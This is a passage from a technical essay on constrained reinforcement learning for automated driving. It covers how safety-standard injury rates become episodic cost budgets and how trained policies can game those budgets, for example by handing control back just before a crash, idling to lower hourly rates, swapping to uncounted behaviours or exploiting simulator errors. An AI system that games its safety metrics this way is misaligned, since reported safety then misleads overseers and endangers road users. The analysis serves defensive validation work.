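A developer can instead constrain hazardous behaviour, which is more frequent than harm. If one hazardous behaviour in 100,000 leads to harm, a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁸ harmful events per episode becomes a limit of 0.004 hazardous behaviours per episode. At that limit, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains about 40 hazardous behaviours, which is enough to adjust the multiplier.

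This is the decomposition from Annex C, and it has the same weakness, because the one-in-100,000 figure depends on the policy. Training makes this worse by rewarding any behaviour that avoids the cost without avoiding the harm. If the cost applies from 1.5 seconds before a collision, the policy can learn to leave 1.6 seconds everywhere, including on wet roads where that is too little.

Both driving experiments show signs of such a gap. At the junction, two of the constrained methods had the same average risk cost of 0.63, but one collided in 34% of episodes and the other in 46%. In the merging experiment, the shield reduced the average cost in dense traffic by more than 90%, while the collision rate stayed at 0.3%. Part of the cost came from manoeuvres that the shield blocks, such as steering to the right after the car had merged, so the shield could lower the cost without preventing any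 collisions.

### Learning to predict the cost

Another remedy is to train a model that estimates the chance of a collision from the current situation. *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024) does this in a driving simulator. The method corrects the estimate for each moment using the estimate for the next one, so a crash also raises the predicted risk for the seconds before it. The policy then receives a risk estimate at every step and learns more from each crash.

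*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost of a rare event over the whole recording in which it happened. This gives the algorithm information about which earlier steps contributed, while the total cost per episode stays the same and the original budget still applies. The method can only redistribute costs that appear in the recordings.

Li and Okhrin (2025) encountered the same sparsity in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, where they trained a policy on recorded American traffic. Their cost, which combines collision probability with severity, was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. Their algorithm revisited surprising moments more often but gave them less weight, so that the repetition would not distort the averages. This method makes better use of the rare events in memory but does not add new ones.

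Estimating cost accurately is a harder problem for a limit this small. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves an upper bound on how far a policy can exceed its cost limit, but even with unlimited episodes that bound is at least as large as the possible bias in the cost estimate. A model that underestimates collision risk by one in a million would be excellent by current standards, but its error would be 25 times the limit.

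### Staging dangerous traffic

Instead of waiting for rare situations, a developer can make the simulator produce them more often and then correct for the exaggeration. Each episode *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator, and the cost estimate becomes

$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, C_i ,$$

where C_i is the cost of episode *i* and *N* the number of episodes.

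Suppose a violent cut-in happens in one real trip out of 100,000, and the policy crashes in 0.4% of these cut-ins. The true rate of such crashes is then 4 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. The simulator stages the cut-in in half of its 10,000 episodes, which gives about 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimated rate is 20 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁸, which matches the true rate. The same number of ordinary episodes would almost certainly have contained no such crash.

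The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 100,000. If the cut-in is three times as common, the policy is three times as dangerous as estimated. Staged cut-ins also provide no information about crashes that begin in other ways. As training improves the policy's handling of cut-ins, more of its remaining crashes occur in other situations, which the developer has to keep searching for.

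Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues automated that search in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations, and dropped uneventful moments from the training data so that learning focused on the critical ones. They aimed to test a finished vehicle faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continued this line of work, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as a reason to give learning systems a continuous measure of risk.

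*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses hostile traffic for training instead of testing, so that its planner learns to cope with simulated attackers. The multipliers on the planner's safety constraints rise when the rate of violations exceeds set thresholds. Without these constraints, the planner could escape an attacker by driving off the road. But an acceptance criterion cannot be applied to the violation rate from such training unless the attacks are weighted to match real traffic.

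### Average, probability and tail

All the budgets described so far limit an average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a limit does not cap the cost of any individual episode. Researchers therefore also use two other kinds of constraint. A probability constraint limits how often an episode's cost may exceed a threshold. A tail constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, for instance the worst 10%.

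The two can favour opposite policies. In this invented example, the cost is the number of people injured, and both policies injure ten people in 10,000 trips.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with injuries | 10 | 1 |
| People injured in each | 1 | 10 |
| Average injured per trip | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability that a trip injures anyone | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People injured in the worst trip | 1 | 10 |

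A constraint on the average does not distinguish policy A from policy B. Policy B does better under a limit on the probability of injury, and policy A does better under a limit on the worst trip in 10,000.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compared average cost with cost in the worst episodes for five standard algorithms on simulated robots that navigate around hazards. The limit on average cost was 25 per episode, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit. In one task, constrained policy optimisation met the limit with an average of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and the robot achieved little.

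Stricter constraints did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, some aimed directly at the tail, but the worst episodes came within budget only after the navigating robots had nearly stopped doing their task. On two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the tail without losing much reward. This is probably because a runner can go fast without exceeding the limit in most episodes, whereas the navigating robots rarely completed an episode that was both safe and productive. A car at a busy junction may be more like the navigating robots, but nobody has repeated the comparison for driving.

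Probability constraints are also harder to train against. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), a small error in the model can push many episodes across the threshold and turn an apparently acceptable policy into an unacceptable one.

If the cost is 1 when the car collides and 0 otherwise, it matters much less whether the constraint applies to the average or to the tail. As long as fewer than 10% of episodes end in a collision, the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes is ten times the overall average, so a limit on the tail average is equivalent to a limit one-tenth as large on the overall average.

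The standards' numerical criteria mostly resemble average constraints. Betschinske and colleagues write the Annex C criterion as an expected rate of hazardous behaviour that must stay below an accepted rate. The EU's indicative figure is in deaths per hour, so policies A and B would score the same under it if the injuries were fatal. BMW's simulation counts each incident once, however many people are injured, so its limits are closer to probability constraints and B would do better under them. None of these criteria limits harm in the worst share of trips, though BMW's separate cap on deaths gives some of the same protection.

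## Rewriting one criterion as an episodic cost constraint

The criterion in BMW's traffic-jam example is simple enough to trace from an injury rate to a training constraint. In the example's illustrative figures, human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour in motorway jams. With a safety factor of 2, the system may cause at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### Published attempts

No published work appears to have rewritten a driving criterion under ISO 21448 as an episodic cost constraint, although most of what is needed exists. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) equates expected cumulative cost with the probability of failure, and its examples include spacecraft control, deaths in intensive care, bankruptcy and factory breakdowns. In these examples, the tolerated probability is taken as given.

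*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closest to this kind of rewriting. It turns a probabilistic safety requirement into a constrained learning problem for episodes of limited length, with a cost that is zero exactly when no state in the episode violates the requirement. Bayesian model checking then tests the trained policy statistically. The method ensures safety only after the algorithm has converged, not during training. *When and How Severely*, by contrast, starts from ISO 21448 but applies its limit only to a finished model.

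*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) argues that maximising expected reward cannot ensure functional safety without a serious variance problem. When accidents are rare, the penalty has to be huge to influence the policy, and then a single accident dominates the estimate. In the paper's design, the learned policy therefore chooses what the car should try to do, and a planner with fixed hard constraints determines the exact path. The weak training signal from rare events supports this objection to expected reward, but the objection concerns training. A developer can still state the criterion as an expected cost and test a finished policy against it.

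The derivation below is original, except for BMW's rate and the results attributed to named works. The other figures in its examples are invented.

### The budget for a 30-minute drive

Let the policy incur a cost of 1 only when it causes a crash that severely injures or kills someone, and let the episode end there. J_C is then the probability of such a crash per episode, and for episodes of exactly 30 minutes the budget is

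$$d = 0.5\ \text{h} \times 7.5 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour} = 3.75 \times 10^{-8} .$$

This permits one severe crash in about 27 million episodes. By the zero-event formula, showing that the rate is no higher at 95% confidence takes about 80 million episodes without such a crash, or 40 million hours of driving. A thousand simulators, each running at ten times real speed, would need five and a half months, and the test would have to be repeated for every new version of the policy.

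Counting hazardous behaviours instead makes the test much shorter. If one hazardous behaviour in 10,000 leads to a severe crash, the budget becomes 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ behaviours per episode, and about 8,000 episodes are enough.

A developer could also count all accidents. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a system that aims to match the average German driver must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. The table lists half this rate to apply the same safety factor.

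| What the cost counts | Limit per hour | Budget per 30-minute episode | Event-free episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁸ | 80 million |
| All accidents | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 million |
| Hazardous behaviours | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 |

The accident limit is only a rough cross-check, because it describes average driving and not motorway jams. The first two rows imply that one accident in 67 injures someone severely. That share is probably lower at jam speeds, so a system that met the accident limit would probably meet the injury limit too.

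The last row assumes that the figure of one in 10,000 is correct, which needs its own evidence. For 95% confidence in the result, a developer could show each part with 97.5% confidence. That takes about 9,800 episodes without a hazardous behaviour, and about 37,000 hazardous behaviours without a severe injury. A policy at its limit would need 98 million ordinary episodes to produce that many hazardous behaviours, so engineers have to stage them, mostly in simulation. They have to use the policy they intend to deploy, because the one-in-10,000 figure depends on how the policy drives.

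### When episodes differ in length

The fixed budget matches the hourly limit only if episodes average 30 minutes, but drives in a jam vary in length. In Werling and colleagues' example product definition, the driver must take over when the jam clears, when it rains, before roadworks and before leaving the motorway. If a policy's drives average 15 minutes, the same budget permits 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe crashes per hour, which equals the human rate and leaves no safety factor. Training under a fixed budget can therefore favour policies that end drives early.

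The exact form compares total harm with total time. Let Δt be the length of a time step in hours and λ the permitted hourly rate. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\sum_t \Delta t\big]} \le \lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(c_t - \lambda\,\Delta t\big)\Big] \le 0 .$$

The two inequalities are equivalent because the expected duration is positive. Each hour of driving adds a credit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and one severe crash cancels the credit from 13 million hours. If every episode lasts 30 minutes, the constraint reduces to the fixed budget.

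Averaging each episode's hourly rate would give a different answer, because it gives short drives as much weight as long ones. Suppose half of all drives last 6 minutes and have a crash probability of 10⁻⁸ per drive, and the other half last 54 minutes and have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing expected crashes by expected hours gives 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the limit, but averaging the two hourly rates gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, which exceeds it.

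This form comes from the theory of renewal systems, which restart after each task and whose tasks can vary in length. Neely (2010), in *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems*, used it for problems such as limiting the average power that wireless devices consume. His algorithm keeps a running account *Z* of how far the system has exceeded its limit. For a driving policy, with *y* harmful events in an episode of *T* hours, the update is

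$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; Z + y - \lambda T\big).$$

Neely likens such accounts to Lagrange multipliers. The weight on harm rises after a crash and falls with every hour driven, rather than with every episode completed. *Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (2026) still uses such accounts for tasks of varying duration.

Neely proves that the long-run average meets the limit, but under conditions that are hard to satisfy in driving. In each round, the algorithm must find a policy whose ratio of expected penalties to expected duration is close to the best available, which requires knowing how dangerous each candidate is. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all the policies used, so the last one, which the carmaker would install, may exceed the limit.

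The sum must not discount later costs. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, an event one minute ahead has a weight of 0.0024. An event at the end of a 30-minute drive would keep 90% of its weight only if the factor were about 0.999994. Common software does not correct for this automatically. In the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the value functions, which predict future reward and cost, train on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. With a factor of 0.99, a policy may therefore learn little from a crash caused by its lane choice a minute earlier.

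*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) says that episodic limits suit quantities such as energy use, but that avoiding accidents requires a limit at every decision. Keeping the expected cost of every tenth of a second to at most λΔt, or about 2 × 10⁻¹², would guarantee the hourly criterion, but no policy could do this. When a lorry suddenly swerves into the lane, even the best response may leave a one-in-a-million chance of a severe crash, almost 500,000 times the limit. The acceptance criterion and a limit on the episode's total cost both permit such moments if they are rare enough. Limits on each decision are more useful for behaviour the car can always control, such as its speed in fog.

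### A limit that follows the conditions

Human drivers are not equally dangerous in every jam. To compare the policy with them under the same conditions, replace the constant λ with a fraction ρ of the human rate *h* on the road and in the conditions *x*ₜ at that moment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(c_t - \rho\, h(x_t)\,\Delta t\big)\Big] \le 0 .$$

A safety factor of 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.5. The policy now receives more credit in conditions that are dangerous for people and less in conditions that are safe for them.

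Researchers at Waymo have estimated several of the rates that such a limit needs, but they give them per mile. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) separated freeway crashes from those on surface streets, using data from four American states. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, added time of day and day of week. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, matched the human crash rates to where and when the fleet drives.

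The public safety hub does not adjust for the time of day, but Waymo (2026) does, comparing 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. The cars had 359 fewer injury crashes overall and 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A benchmark averaged over the day would miss much of the extra risk people face at night. These figures cover injury crashes of all kinds in American cities, so a developer would still need separate rates for severe crashes in motorway jams.

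### Adding easy hours

A policy can lower its hourly rate by spending more time in low-risk situations. Suppose human drivers in jams spend 60% of their time moving, with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe crashes per hour of movement, and the rest standing still at practically no risk. Their overall rate is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose also that a learned policy causes 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe crashes per hour of movement, more than half the human figure. It can still pass the fixed limit by pulling away late and so standing still for longer.

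| Share of time moving | Policy's rate per hour | Fixed limit | Limit that follows the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ (fails) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ (fails) |
| 40% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ (passes) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ (fails) |

The limit that follows the conditions prevents this, because standing still earns no credit.

Learned policies sometimes avoid collisions by hardly moving. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares twelve ways of rewarding a simulated car. One earlier method, which penalised collisions but gave little reason to make progress, covered an average of 14 metres per episode and collided in 8.3% of episodes. The paper's own method covered 1.3 kilometres and collided in 19%. A collision budget per episode would therefore have favoured the earlier method, even though it had 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6 for the paper's own method. Dividing the collision rates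 by the average distances gives a smaller gap, 5.9 against 0.14 per kilometre, but the same ranking.

The repair requires the number of hours people drive and the number of severe crashes they have in each condition. Human data by time of day are scarce, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues needed a new source of mileage. Finer categories each contain fewer crashes. BMW's example has 150 severe or fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours, so fifteen equally common categories would have about ten each. If each injury came from a separate crash, the 95% interval around ten would run from about 5 to 18, making each human rate uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

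A policy can still choose the easiest moments within a category. It can also gain by choosing conditions where people crash often, as the robotaxi fleet did in the invented city centre, unless the developer bases the allowance on how people would have made the same trip.

### Handing control back before the crash

If the episode ends when the driver takes over, a crash one second later adds nothing to the episode's cost. Training can therefore favour a policy that hands over control whenever a collision becomes likely.

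Real crashes show why the cut-off matters. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the driver-assistance system Autopilot struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact, so a count limited to crashes with Autopilot active at impact could have missed crashes that began under its control. NHTSA did not conclude that Tesla designed the system to escape responsibility. Drivers must supervise this kind of system throughout, and where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds.

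NHTSA's reporting rule closes most of this gap. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), companies must report qualifying crashes if the system was in use at the time of the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. A developer can apply the same window in training by continuing each episode for 30 seconds after the handover, with a simulated human driving, and counting any severe crash in that time against the policy.

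This uses little of a well-designed system's budget. At the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of a severe crash in 30 seconds is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, about 3% of the budget for a half-hour drive. If drivers who have just looked up from a book are ten times as likely to have one, the chance rises to a third of the budget. The constraint then favors handing over earlier or at a calmer moment.

A policy can get around any fixed window. It could hand over 40 seconds before its lane ends, with no gap in the next lane, and the crash that follows would not count against it. A five-minute window would include that crash, but it would also count the risk of ordinary human driving against the policy, which at the average human rate would use up a third of the budget. The developer could subtract the risk the driver would have faced anyway, if someone can estimate it. The result also depends on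 the simulated driver. If that driver always looks up within two seconds and brakes correctly, even a reckless handover will appear harmless.

### Replacing one behaviour with a worse one

A constraint on hazardous behaviour covers only the behaviours that the developer lists. Suppose that one in 10,000 cases of unneeded braking and one in 100 sudden swerves lead to a severe crash, but the cost counts only the braking. A policy brakes unnecessarily 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ times per episode, which is exactly its budget. Further training reduces this to 10⁻⁴ but introduces 10⁻⁴ sudden swerves per episode. The recorded cost falls by almost three quarters, while the chance of a severe crash per episode rises to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 27 times the limit.

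*DriveVLM-RL* tested three methods with the collision penalty removed from training. Hitting a vehicle still ended the episode, so the policy lost any further reward, but hitting a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist) had no consequence. At the end of training, all three methods still hit a vulnerable road user in 27% to 34% of episodes. The method that hit vehicles least often, in 17% of episodes, hit vulnerable road users most often, an average of 608 times during training, compared with 476 for the paper's own method. This ranking is weak evidence because each method had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

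The repair is to charge each behaviour according to the harm it is likely to cause. If *q*_b is the probability that behaviour *b* leads to a severe crash, and *n*_b the number of times it occurs in an episode, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_b q_b\, n_b\Big] \le 3.75 \times 10^{-8} .$$

Swerving now has 100 times the cost of unneeded braking, so the policy can no longer lower its total cost by replacing unneeded braking with swerving. But the cost assigned to every behaviour has to be accurate. If the developer sets one ten times too low, the policy can lower its total cost by switching to that behaviour. It can do the same with a behaviour missing from the list, which has a cost of zero.

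Assigning a cost to types of collision, like those that Warg and colleagues define, makes the list complete, because a crash then incurs a cost however it came about. But the table of budgets shows that counting all accidents takes 150 times as many event-free episodes as counting hazardous behaviours. A developer can use both, constraining the more frequent hazardous behaviours during training and checking the finished policy against accidents. Neither count includes a crash between two other cars as they avoid the automated one, unless the simulator attributes it to the policy.

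### Scenarios missing from the simulator

Every expected value so far is an average over the situations that the simulator produces, so a situation it never produces adds nothing to the expected cost, however high the cost of that situation would have been.

In a standing jam, people sometimes get out of their cars. Suppose the simulator doesn't include this, but it happens near the automated car once in 100,000 hours, and in 1% of those cases the car pulls away and severely injures the person. This alone causes 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, which is more than the limit, but the policy's simulated cost stays the same.

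The shorter test is also unlikely to reveal the problem. Even if all 8,000 episodes took place on real roads, 4,000 hours of driving would have only a 4% chance of including one such encounter. The 40-million-hour test would include about 400. Counting hazardous behaviours therefore reduces the driving required, but also makes the test less likely to include situations that nobody expected.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods. After release, the manufacturer must monitor cars in the field and, among other things, check whether its estimate of residual risk was accurate. Under BMW's framework, the company can also temporarily switch the system off on particular stretches of road if monitoring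 reveals a problem.

Software can also search for such scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts with features such as hidden objects, clutter or narrow passages, and runs them in a 3D simulation. If the navigation software violates a safety boundary, the framework flags the layout as a previously unknown, unsafe scenario. This helps developers extend their training set, but the search can find only what the simulation can represent. It also does not measure how often a scenario occurs on the road, and developers need that frequency to add the scenario's risk to the total.

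Even an ordinary change of location can affect performance. *DriveVLM-RL* tested its trained cars on ten unfamiliar routes, which contained nothing as unusual as a person climbing out of a car. The average collision speed rose from 0.004 to 1.75 km/h for the paper's own method and from 0.008 to 10 km/h for an earlier method by the same researchers. Cars trained with four other methods had moved at least a little in training but came almost to a standstill on the new routes. The results vary widely between runs. In their review of work on performance targets under ISO 21448, Patel and Jung found no earlier study of whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

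### Errors in the simulator

Training searches for policies with a low simulated cost. Some of these are safe, and others appear safe because the simulator underestimates their risk. A longer search is more likely to find policies whose risk is underestimated.

Suppose 1,000 policies each cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe crashes per hour, twice the limit. The simulator's estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, but about a third are too high or too low by more than a factor of two. Around 160 policies will then appear to meet the limit. The one with the lowest estimate will typically appear to cause about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ severe crashes per hour, about a fifth of the limit, although it is no safer than the rest. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 1,000 variants and moves step by step towards those with the lowest estimates.

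In a traffic jam, the error might lie in the simulated drivers. If the driver behind always reacts within one second, the policy can brake late and hard without ever being hit, but on a real motorway some drivers are looking at their phones and react more slowly. Running more episodes in the same simulator would increase statistical confidence in the low cost without correcting this error. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on 100 episodes separate from training. This guards against a lucky training run, but testing in the same simulator cannot reveal the simulator's errors.

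Validation therefore needs evidence from a source the policy was not trained against, such as another simulator, recorded traffic or the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulated driving test for estimating crash rates. Its simulated traffic imitates recorded human driving, but may produce the wrong number of crashes because dangerous events are rare in those recordings. The researchers adjust how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

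They assume that the crashes caused by an error increase in proportion to how often drivers make it. This is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash requires two drivers to be distracted at once, doubling the frequency of distraction roughly quadruples the number of crashes. The calibration also uses crashes from existing traffic, so it cannot show whether simulated people respond realistically to a car that drives unlike any human.

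A second simulator with independent errors would expose most of the 160 misleading policies, since each would again have only a 16% chance of appearing acceptable. But if both simulators use the same model of the driver behind, the policy that exploits it will pass both. Road tests do not have this weakness, but at these rates they can check hazardous behaviours and the simulation's realism much sooner than severe injuries.

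Validation loses its independence if developers keep using it to improve the policy. Suppose they retrain the policy after each failed test, and every version is exactly at the limit. If they test each version on fresh episodes at 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty versions passes by luck. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they could plan for twenty attempts and require 99.75% confidence in each, which doubles the test from 8,000 to about 16,000 event-free episodes. This correction does not help if they reuse the same episodes after each failure, because they are then fitting the policy to the test.
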